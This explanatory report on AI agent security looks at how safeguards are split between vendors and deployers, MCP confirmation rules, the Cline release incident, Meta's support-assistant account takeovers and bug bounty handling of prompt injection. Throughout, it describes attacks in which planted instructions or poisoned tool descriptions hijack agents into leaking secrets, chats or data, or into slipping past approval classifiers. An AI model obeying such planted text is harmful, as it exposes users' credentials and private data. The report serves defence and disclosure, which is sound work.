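Google described a gateway that all traffic from its personal agent, Gemini Spark, passes through. Google also keeps the user's login details away from the agent. The gateway applies data loss prevention policies, which inspect both the data being sent and its destination. This inspection could catch private data on its way to an approved service, which a list of approved domains would miss. It works best for data with a recognisable format, such as card numbers and passwords. If a planted instruction had the agent describe a confidential plan in its own words, the gateway would have to recognise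 the plan without a fixed pattern to match.

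## Safeguards left to customers and integrators

Google can route all of Gemini Spark's traffic through one gateway because it runs the whole service. But most agents combine parts from several companies. Even if each company offers a good safeguard, the finished agent may lack it, because the customer or integrator has to turn it on, connect it properly and avoid undoing it.

### Who controls which part

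HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relationships, lets businesses create Breeze agents by filling in fields in ready-made prompts. The case study by Staufer and colleagues shows how this divides control. The last column of the table is partly inferred from each company's position.

| Party | In Breeze | What it controls | What it can't easily know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | OpenAI | The model's training against planted instructions | Which tools and data the finished agent will use |
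| Agent builder | HubSpot | Prompt templates, approval settings and tool permissions | What each customer will use the agent for |
| Tool supplier | HubSpot or another company | What a tool does and whose requests it accepts | What else the agent can read or send |
| Deploying business | HubSpot's customer | The task, the data, staff roles and what starts the agent | How the model behaves in situations nobody has tested |

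By default, HubSpot requires approval for a Breeze agent's actions, and customers can change this when they create the agent. But an agent that starts automatically, such as when someone updates a record, can work in the background without approval. HubSpot mainly uses tool permissions and staff roles to restrict what agents do. These can keep an agent out of a confidential record, but they don't stop a planted message from misdirecting the agent within the records it is allowed to use.

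Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent a "joint product" that neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls. Other agent-building platforms, including Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about any built-in protection. A customer has to know that a module exists, add it at the right point and keep it there when the workflow changes. The same company can therefore protect users differently in different products. OpenAI built purchase confirmations into ChatGPT Agent, but a business that uses AgentKit has to choose its own guardrails.

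Customers can also change the model. Nine of the Index's 30 agents let them choose models from several providers. A customer who switches models to save money may therefore weaken the agent's resistance to prompt injection without changing any security settings.

### "Should" and "must" in the Model Context Protocol

Twenty of the Index's agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), making it the most common standard for connecting tools. A tool supplier runs a server that lists tools, each with a name, description and input format. A client in the agent's application fetches the list and gives it to the model, which decides which tools to call.

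In technical standards, "must" and "should" have fixed meanings. A program that breaks a "must" rule doesn't conform to the standard. Developers can depart from a "should" rule without anyone's approval and still conform, as long as they have a good reason and have considered the consequences.

The July 2026 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends human confirmation but does not require it. For safety, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, and applications should present confirmation prompts. The maintainers kept this recommendation from the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision. The specification also lets developers design the user interaction however they like.

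The rule about trusting tools is stricter, since clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Annotations are optional properties that describe a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. The quoted sentence doesn't mention the free-text description, a separate field that the model also reads. Developers also have to decide for themselves which servers to trust, so an application that trusts every server its user adds could arguably comply.

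Tool suppliers have firmer duties than agent builders. Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call them and clean up their outputs. Clients are only advised to ask the user before sensitive operations, such as deleting a file, and to show the user a tool's inputs to prevent data leaks. Some of the client's firmest duties concern formatting. A client that connects over the web, for example, must reject a tool with a malformed header label.

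Leaving confirmation optional is defensible, because requiring it would exclude agents that run overnight with nobody present and add to the prompts that many users already approve out of habit. However, the protocol doesn't require applications that omit confirmation to use another safeguard, such as a sandbox or a reviewing model.

Access control has a similar gap. According to TinyFish, the US National Security Agency noted in May 2026 guidance that authorization, which establishes what a client may do, is optional in MCP. TinyFish adds that many implementations skip it.

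### What client programs do

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) measured how often developers follow the recommendation to ask. They searched GitHub and used a language model to identify 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. A second model classified the controls in each application's code. The researchers checked 30 applications by hand and found that 96.5% of the labels were correct.

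| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs of MCP activity | 90.8% |
| A list of enabled servers or tools | 77.2% |
| User approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |
| Neither a list nor approval | 20.0% |

Logs help people investigate a mistake but don't prevent it. With an allowlist, the user approves tools in advance, and the model can then call them without asking. Someone who approves a mail tool for sending routine replies may also have allowed the model to forward private messages to a stranger.

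Two chat applications show how widely developers' choices differ. NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool and records it in a log. ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user can't dismiss without allowing or cancelling the call. The protocol only recommends confirmation, so both designs can conform to it.

Not all of the 62.8% of applications without an approval step put users at risk. About a fifth of the sample is tools for building or testing AI systems, and another tenth is infrastructure that end users never operate directly. The study also counted small and popular projects equally and did not cover closed commercial products. On the other hand, the researchers checked the code but did not run the applications, so some of the 37.2% with an approval step may let users turn it off.

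Approval also matters more now than when Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. Majeed and colleagues cite an analysis of 177,436 tools in which the share of use involving tools that change something, rather than only read or calculate, grew from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious tool description could hijack an agent, an attack known as tool poisoning. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven client programs against it in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. Five of the seven did not check descriptions for malicious instructions before passing them to the model, and the protocol doesn't require clients to do so. An earlier study they cite found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers.

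Six of the seven clients ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but some protected users better than others. Huang and colleagues also found that the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline displayed all of a tool's inputs, as the protocol recommends, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. A user could easily approve a call without seeing the part that mattered.

### Permissions in sample configurations

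Developers often start from a configuration that someone else has published. If it grants an agent broad permissions to keep a demonstration simple, everyone who copies it grants their own agent those permissions too.

Broad permissions are fairly rare in public coding-agent configurations. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 configurations on GitHub. Only 67 (2.5%) let the agent run any shell command or gave it similarly broad access through programs such as Python. In 101 configurations (3.8%), a separate setting gave broad advance approval to tools used by a skill, a reusable set of instructions for the agent.

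A more common problem was that 260 configurations (9.8% of the total, and 24.5% of those that used MCP) named an MCP package without specifying its version. Someone who copies such a file may install newer code than the file's author tried, including code from an attacker who has since taken over the package.

These figures probably understate how much freedom people give agents in practice. Published project files don't include the settings users keep on their own computers, and many Claude Code users have rules there that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Kapner and colleagues did not measure how many people copied each configuration or whether anyone was harmed.

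Copied settings are riskier in GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically when something happens in a software project. Many projects now use it to start an agent when someone proposes a change or files an issue (a bug report or request), and on a public project that person can be a stranger.

*GHAgentCI* (2026) examined 9,265 workflows that start agents. Of these, 327 used a trigger that can expose a project's stored passwords and keys to outsiders' code, and only 55% of the 327 restricted who could set it off. The remaining workflows, about 147, are a small share of the total, but they lacked the restriction where it would have been most useful.

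Many suppliers leave it to the author of an agentic workflow to restrict who can start it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) analysed 1,033 reusable components for such workflows and found that only 21 had explicit controls on who could start them. The same component could be safe in one project and open to attack in another, depending on the workflow around it.

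The most widely used component in that study was Anthropic's Claude Code action, which appeared in 5,212 workflows. By default, only people with permission to change the project can start it. A developer can lift this restriction, but Anthropic's *Security* (2025) calls the option "RISKY" and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as those that label issues.

Tenki, a company that sells code-review software, reports that Anthropic's own sample workflow for sorting issues nevertheless let anyone start the agent, and that other projects copied the sample. Developers who copied it could miss the warning unless they also read the security page.

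A later change drafted for Anthropic's component would stop the workflow with an error unless the developer explicitly acknowledged the risk. It also added the acknowledgement to the sample workflows, so anyone who copied a sample would copy the acknowledgement too, without necessarily thinking about the risk. It is unclear whether Anthropic adopted the change.

### The unauthorised Cline release

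Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, used Anthropic's component in a workflow that sorted the issues people filed about its product. The company added the workflow on 21 December 2025, according to its *Postmortem* (2026). The workflow let any GitHub user start the agent and gave the agent shell access. It is unclear whether Cline's settings came from Anthropic's sample.

Cline let the agent read the project's files and edit issues, but not change the code. This limit might have seemed to satisfy Anthropic's advice about limited permissions, but it did not protect the credentials for publishing Cline's software. The agent had a shell, so it could run other programs, and GitHub let its workflow share temporary storage with the workflow that prepared Cline's nightly releases. The release workflow held the publishing credentials, so an outsider who hijacked the sorting agent could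 eventually reach them.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan made the problem public on 9 February, 39 days later. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes, which suggests the delay had little to do with the difficulty of the fix.

Cline also began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages, so the exposed token remained valid. Cline checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but that page didn't show the exposed one.

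On 17 February, someone used the token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline found no other changes and no malicious code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the version was available for about eight hours and that Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected. Cline has since changed how it authorises releases.

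AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reports that the attacker obtained the credentials by exploiting the sorting agent. It lists Anthropic among the system's developers, and Cline as both a deployer and a victim. Cline was Anthropic's customer and also supplied software to its own users, so its mistake as a customer harmed those users. Cline's approval prompts could not have protected them from OpenClaw, which arrived during installation, before the agent had shown them any prompts.

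Other projects have made similar choices. GitHub Security Lab found one where outsiders could start a Claude-based sorting agent by opening an issue, and the agent's workflow had access to a secret key.

Deployers weren't responsible for every problem with Anthropic's component. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that the component itself could expose a workflow's secrets when an agent processed untrusted content. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, Anthropic rated flaws in the component 7.8 out of 10 for severity and said attackers had exploited some variants before they were disclosed. To fix the flaws, Anthropic had to provide a newer version and deployers had to install it.

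### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI assistant to help people resolve problems with their Facebook and Instagram accounts (Tangermann, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, 2026). Meta had already promoted the security of its support system in a December post, saying its systems were better than ever at recognising users' devices and familiar locations (quoted in Engadget, *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, 2026).

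From about 17 April until early June, attackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by having the assistant send password resets to email addresses they controlled. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The attackers could read direct messages and obtain contact details and dates of birth. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, were not vulnerable.

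In its breach notice, Meta said the tool had "functioned as intended" and blamed separate code that should have compared the address in the request with the address on the account. This may describe the software accurately, but users depended on the assistant and the account system working together. Meta disabled the assistant, removed the faulty code and began checking its other chatbots.

The missing safeguard was an ordinary, non-AI access check. A better-trained model might have refused some suspicious requests, but comparing two email addresses would have blocked every reset of this kind, however the attacker worded the request. Partly for this reason, MCP requires tool suppliers to implement access control, though there is no indication that Meta's tool used the protocol.

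### Does only the deployer know the context?

Vendors that leave safeguards optional can argue that only the deployer knows what an agent is for. HubSpot can't tell which of a customer's records are confidential, and the maintainers of MCP can't tell whether a tool will read a weather forecast or delete a database. Defaults strict enough for a hospital could also make the product useless to a florist.

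Yang and colleagues' tests of approval classifiers support part of this argument. The classifiers approved far fewer out-of-scope actions once the user had stated limits that no vendor could have supplied. Kapner and colleagues similarly argue that broad permissions may be reasonable for an agent working in a disposable environment with no passwords.

Cline's case is less favourable to the argument. Cline knew it had opened its workflow to the public and given the agent a shell, but it apparently didn't appreciate what the shared storage made possible. Anthropic didn't need to know anything about Cline's business to recognise that combining public access with a shell was dangerous. Both settings were in the configuration, so the component could have been designed not to run with them together. Anthropic's default was sound, and Cline is responsible for changing it and for ignoring Khan's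 report. Anthropic still shares some responsibility for the general problem if, as Tenki reports, its sample encouraged developers to open the agent to everyone.

The argument doesn't excuse Meta, which supplied the assistant, ran the account system and deployed both. Meta had all the context it needed, including the correct email address on file, and still left out the check. When one company is in charge, there are no handovers between companies, but its teams can still assume that another team's code will catch a bad request.

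Deployers also lack information that vendors have. A business that uses HubSpot's Breeze agent can't inspect how OpenAI trained the underlying model, and it can't judge HubSpot's penetration test without seeing the method or results. A vendor that expects customers to choose their own safeguards has to tell them which attacks each option stops and what remains possible with the option off.

The need for context therefore justifies letting customers adjust a safeguard, but not shipping it switched off. HubSpot's default approval requirement is a reasonable compromise, because customers can remove the prompt for actions they know are harmless. For agents that start automatically, HubSpot could similarly hold any message to an outside address until an employee approves it, unless the customer has exempted that type of message. A business that sends thousands of routine order confirmations would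 then need one exception, and an employee would still have to approve the message if a planted instruction led the agent to email the customer list to a stranger.

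## Bug bounties, disclosure and fixes

Customers who keep a vendor's default safeguards depend on the vendor to fix them when they fail. Many AI companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws privately. Before a company pays for a report or fixes the problem, it has to decide whether the failed safeguard was a security boundary, meaning a protection whose failure it accepts as a vulnerability. Companies have decided this differently for similar failures. According to the researcher who tested auto mode, the default safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic decided that it is not a security boundary.

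### From a private report to a public entry

A researcher sends the vendor a report with enough detail to repeat the attack. Anthropic and xAI, among others, receive these reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for clients. In triage, staff try to reproduce the attack and check it against the programme's scope, the list of problems it accepts. If the report qualifies, they rate its severity, decide on a payment and work on a fix. The vendor may then publish an advisory and an entry in the CVE catalogue, which security teams and automated scanners use to find vulnerable software.

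A serious flaw can go through most of these steps without reaching the catalogue. The security researcher Aonan Guan reported similar flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. All three agents read text that outsiders can post on a software project, and instructions planted there could make them reveal the project's secret keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the companies responded. Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. It could, and Anthropic raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. In November it paid $100 and updated the security section of its documentation. GitHub first called its flaw a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

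None of the three companies published an advisory or a CVE entry. Guan objects that some projects keep running an older version of a component, and their scanners won't warn them without an entry. Microsoft has published entries when customers had less need of a warning. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* records a flaw in a Microsoft 365 Copilot service that runs only on Microsoft's servers.

### What the written rules accept

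OpenAI has the most explicit rules on agents. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as conventional security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of prompt injection when an attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Researchers can also report other harmful agent actions if they show "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, are out of scope. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with suggested remedies.

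A model's output varies, so staff can't easily confirm an attack that rarely works. The 50% success threshold addresses this problem, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time, for example, would probably work within a few attempts.

Google's AI bug bounty, which began in October 2025, seems to pay for what a prompt injection does to a victim and not for the injection alone. That would explain why two accounts of its scope seem to contradict each other. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists injections that qualify, including one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker. Google's most serious category,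 as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, covers changes to a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact".

An early 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explains why a company might not promise to fix every problem it pays people to report. It distinguishes security vulnerabilities, where "an identified loophole requires a fix", from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". For an abuse risk, Google aims to limit exploitation at scale and may leave the feature in place. The newer programme lists rewards for both in a single table, so an injection can earn money as either.

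Anthropic's rules give less detail about agents. The version of 7 May 2026 limits the bounty to flaws in "our infrastructure and code" and excludes "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks. It doesn't mention prompt injection. A hijacked agent involves both a model's response and the code that carries it out, so researchers can't tell from the rules whether their report will qualify. Guan's report did, but Anthropic paid very little for a flaw it had rated 9.4, probably because the rules set a $100 reward for reports that lead it to document a risk. Anthropic has offered far more for jailbreaks in a separate programme. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, from May 2025, describes rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden questions, against Anthropic's safeguards on weapons information.

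Two notes in the May rules concern Claude Code. Under the first, ways to bypass the approval prompt for commands count as vulnerabilities, although Anthropic was working on a general fix and expected to close many new reports as duplicates. The second covers the mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking. If another program later runs a file the agent has changed, Anthropic holds the user responsible for having chosen that mode. Pillar Security's sandbox escapes worked in much the same way, and Cursor and OpenAI patched the ones in their products. Unlike Claude Code's editing mode, those products came with a promise that the sandbox would contain the agent.

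Microsoft accepts at least some indirect injections as vulnerabilities. It gave EchoLeak a CVE entry, and later gave another, CVE-2026-55145, to a set of flaws in Outlook's Copilot. These flaws let instructions in an outside email change meeting times in a daily summary or insert internal material into a reply to the attacker. Changing meeting times leaks nothing, so Microsoft also counts misleading the user as a vulnerability.

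### Auto mode and the "Informative" decision

In August 2026 Johann Rehberger reported that, in a small test, Claude Code's auto mode usually failed to stop an attack made up of steps that each looked harmless. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* relays Rehberger's account of Anthropic's response. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", a label for reports that contain useful information but that it won't treat as vulnerabilities. It described auto mode as a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, and said a classifier couldn't be expected to catch a determined attack of this kind. Anthropic considers the real boundary to be isolation by the operating system together with limits on network access.

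Anthropic has treated failures of that boundary differently. Willison's post on the Claude Cowork leak mentioned no fix, but Anthropic has since described a check that lets Cowork upload files only with the login token issued to the user's session. Anthropic also patched the flaws that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. According to Akto, a security vendor, one of these flaws has a CVE entry with a severity of 8.7 and was patched in October 2025.

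| What failed | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code ran a project's code before the user trusted the folder | Patch and CVE entry |
| Cowork's network limit allowed uploads to an attacker's account | New check on uploads |
| An agent that reviews code on GitHub revealed secret keys | $100 and a change to the documentation |
| Auto mode approved a harmful series of actions | Closed as Informative |

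In the first two cases, ordinary code failed to enforce a rule, and engineers could find and close the gap. In the last two, a model misjudged its input, and a patch for one such mistake may not prevent the next. Anthropic already knows from its own tests that auto mode misses some dangerous actions, and a list that counted every miss as a vulnerability would never be finished.

Another argument for Anthropic's decision is that auto mode's classifier took over the user's job of approving commands, so its mistakes resemble a user's careless approvals. When a user approves a harmful command, nobody considers it a flaw in the approval prompt. A trick that made Claude Code skip the classifier would be closer to the prompt bypasses that Anthropic's rules accept as valid reports.

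But the classifier, unlike the user's judgement, is Anthropic's product, and Anthropic has promoted it with some confidence. At a conference in July, Anthropic's Cat Wu said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". When Anthropic announced the new default in August, it reported that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure tested, and that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against it.

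Anthropic also cautioned in the same announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and in its post on containment that protection in the model layer "will never be 100% effective". Rehberger sees mixed messages in the zero success rate and the closed report. Crosley thinks they are compatible and that the mistake was marketing the zero as a property of the product. The claims are mostly about averages, and a safeguard can do better than the average user but still fail against a skilled attacker.

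The zero also came from tests of a different kind of attack. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker. A test of injections could therefore produce a perfect score without covering Rehberger's attack, which resolves the apparent contradiction. But a user who wants protection from hostile websites probably won't care which category an attack belongs to.

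Calling auto mode a convenience feature is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's description of its purpose. Anthropic says in its containment post that the model layer has to "pick up the slack" when defences in the environment aren't available, and that auto mode is designed for this. Many users are in that position, because Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off by default. Manual mode doesn't supply the missing boundary either. According to Anthropic's documentation, the limit on working outside the project folder is only a prompt for the user's approval, so an approved command can write anywhere the user can. Someone who accepts the default settings on their own computer gets the best-effort classifier without the isolation that Anthropic considers the real boundary.

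Closing the report is therefore easier to defend than the combination of defaults. Anthropic could resolve the conflict by turning on the sandbox by default, or by telling users, when they first start auto mode, that it expects some attacks to get through.

The cryptographer Matthew Green argues, in an essay Crosley discusses, that isolation also has limits because a useful agent's sandbox needs an opening for outside information. But a vendor can list a sandbox's openings and examine each one, which it can't do for every sequence of actions a classifier might misjudge.

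A company can still improve its product after closing a report as Informative. On 1 September Anthropic released a version of Claude Code in which auto mode no longer approved certain attempts to get around containment, unless the user's set-up marked them as expected. Claude Code also began asking for permission before its first read of a file outside the project. Crosley points out that the release notes don't indicate whether either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

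OpenAI's rules might have led to a different decision about a similar attack on Codex. Its bounty accepts harmful agent actions that don't fit its definition of injection, if the harm is material. A researcher who reported the attack as an injection would have to show that it worked at least half the time. Three successes in five runs can't establish that, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 88% (95% Wilson interval).

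### How long fixes take

Håkon Måløy told Microsoft on 6 March 2026 that instructions hidden in one document could make Copilot for Word copy them into the next. He and Microsoft extended the usual 90-day publication deadline to 144 days, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. In early April a new version of Copilot's editing feature stopped the original attack, but a reworded one still worked. Microsoft opened a second case the day after Måløy reported this. On 14 July it moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and by the next day Måløy had a working attack again.

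When Måløy published at the end of July, there was still no full mitigation. In a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), he writes that each of Microsoft's fixes had blocked "the specific payloads reported", while the wider class of attacks "remains exploitable". He praises Microsoft's cooperation and attributes the delay to the nature of the problem. The model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the document has already influenced what the model writes. A detector placed in front of the model would face the same difficulty.

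Two other Copilot flaws that Måløy found in 2026 had better outcomes. One let a hostile web page plant a false memory that followed the user into later sessions, and Microsoft fixed it for every customer without their having to do anything. The other was the set of Outlook flaws with the CVE entry, but that fix works only if the organisation has turned on a setting that labels email from outside senders. Microsoft may have found these two easier to fix because it can restrict when Copilot saves a memory or mark which emails come from outside, whereas Copilot for Word has to use material from source documents to do what the user asked.

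xAI gave much less attention to the flaw in its assistant, Grok. On 3 June 2026 Adversa AI reported that planted instructions could make Grok send a user's chats and other personal information to an outsider. xAI acknowledged the report without giving a date for a fix, and didn't answer follow-up messages on 4 and 10 August, according to Cyber Security News. The researchers could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, 77 days after their report. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported the next day that Grok was still leaking data.

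About 40% of some 20 attempts against Grok succeeded. The rest failed because of errors in carrying out the attack, not because a safeguard blocked them. A 40% success rate would have missed OpenAI's 50% threshold, although the leak happened on a live product with no warning to the user. At the time of the reports, there was no CVE entry, public patch or known abuse.

xAI had dismissed earlier warnings. In 2024 Rehberger reported several Grok flaws and spent weeks answering the company's questions. As Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, recounts, xAI then closed all of them as "Informational".

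The company, by then part of SpaceX, responded much faster in July 2026, when a researcher found that its coding agent, Grok Build, was uploading entire code repositories to the company's storage. Within days it said it would delete the data, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Deleting files it controls is easier than making a model resist planted instructions, which may account for much of the difference in speed. Publicity may also have helped, as it did with Cline, which acted on a private report only after the researcher went public.

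A vendor can also fix a flaw but decline to pay for the report. Anthropic did this with the gap in Claude's web-fetch tool, saying it had already found the problem. This follows its written rules, under which it pays only for the first report of a flaw. But outsiders can't check when the company found a flaw or how long the fix would have taken without the report.

### Audits by outside companies

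Bounty reports arrive whenever someone happens to find a flaw, whereas an audit can cover a chosen set of attacks, count the ones that fail, and test the product again after the vendor changes it. Apollo Research did all three in its two-week test of auto mode. Its attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier explicit rules about which kinds of information are sensitive and where the agent may send it.

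The retest on unseen attacks makes this audit more useful than most. But Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results, in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The Trajectory Labs test, reported in the same post, had no retest, so it doesn't show whether any change made Claude Code safer.

Other assurances cover less than a buyer might assume. Anthropic's documentation refers users to a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. Both are standard outside checks on how a company manages security, but neither measures how often an agent follows a planted instruction. Anthropic also reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria, but it "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server", though a user could easily mistake a listing for an audit.

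Anthropic has published the code for the program that runs Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can audit it without waiting for an invitation. But auto mode's classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, so outsiders can only test how it behaves.

### Why counts of flaws give no failure rate

A reproduced attack proves that a safeguard failed in at least one version and configuration. A series of reports can also show that a fix was too narrow, as with Copilot for Word, or that several companies made the same mistake. The number of known flaws in a product depends heavily on who was looking for them, so it is a poor basis for ranking products.

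In August 2025 Rehberger published one report a day on flaws in AI tools. By the middle of the month he had covered ten products or product families, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and Google's Jules, according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025). A chart of published flaws would rise sharply that month because of one researcher's work, and an agent he didn't test would look better on it even if it had the same problems. Researchers also choose whom to tell. Adversa AI did not tell Google when it found that a technique related to the Grok leak got past Gemini's content filters, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*.

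Vendors' policies affect the count just as much. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company has agreed in writing. It also pays one bounty for several flaws with the same cause, so counting payments would undercount the flaws. A report that a company closes as Informative may become public only if the researcher writes about it, as Rehberger did. Microsoft has assigned several CVE entries to Copilot flaws, while the Grok leak had none in August. Comparing the two assistants by CVE entries would therefore penalise Microsoft for disclosing its flaws.

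Suppose two agents each have 20 exploitable flaws. Researchers study the first closely and find ten, all of which its vendor publishes. They find four in the second, and its vendor publishes one. The public record then lists ten flaws for the first agent and one for the second, although the two are equally vulnerable.

Even a complete list of flaws would not show how often a safeguard fails. One flaw may work half the time and another once in a thousand attempts, and attackers may use the first every day or never. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many attacks reached the agent, including those the safeguard stopped. Vendors see more of this traffic than anyone else, but they also cannot count attacks that nobody detected.
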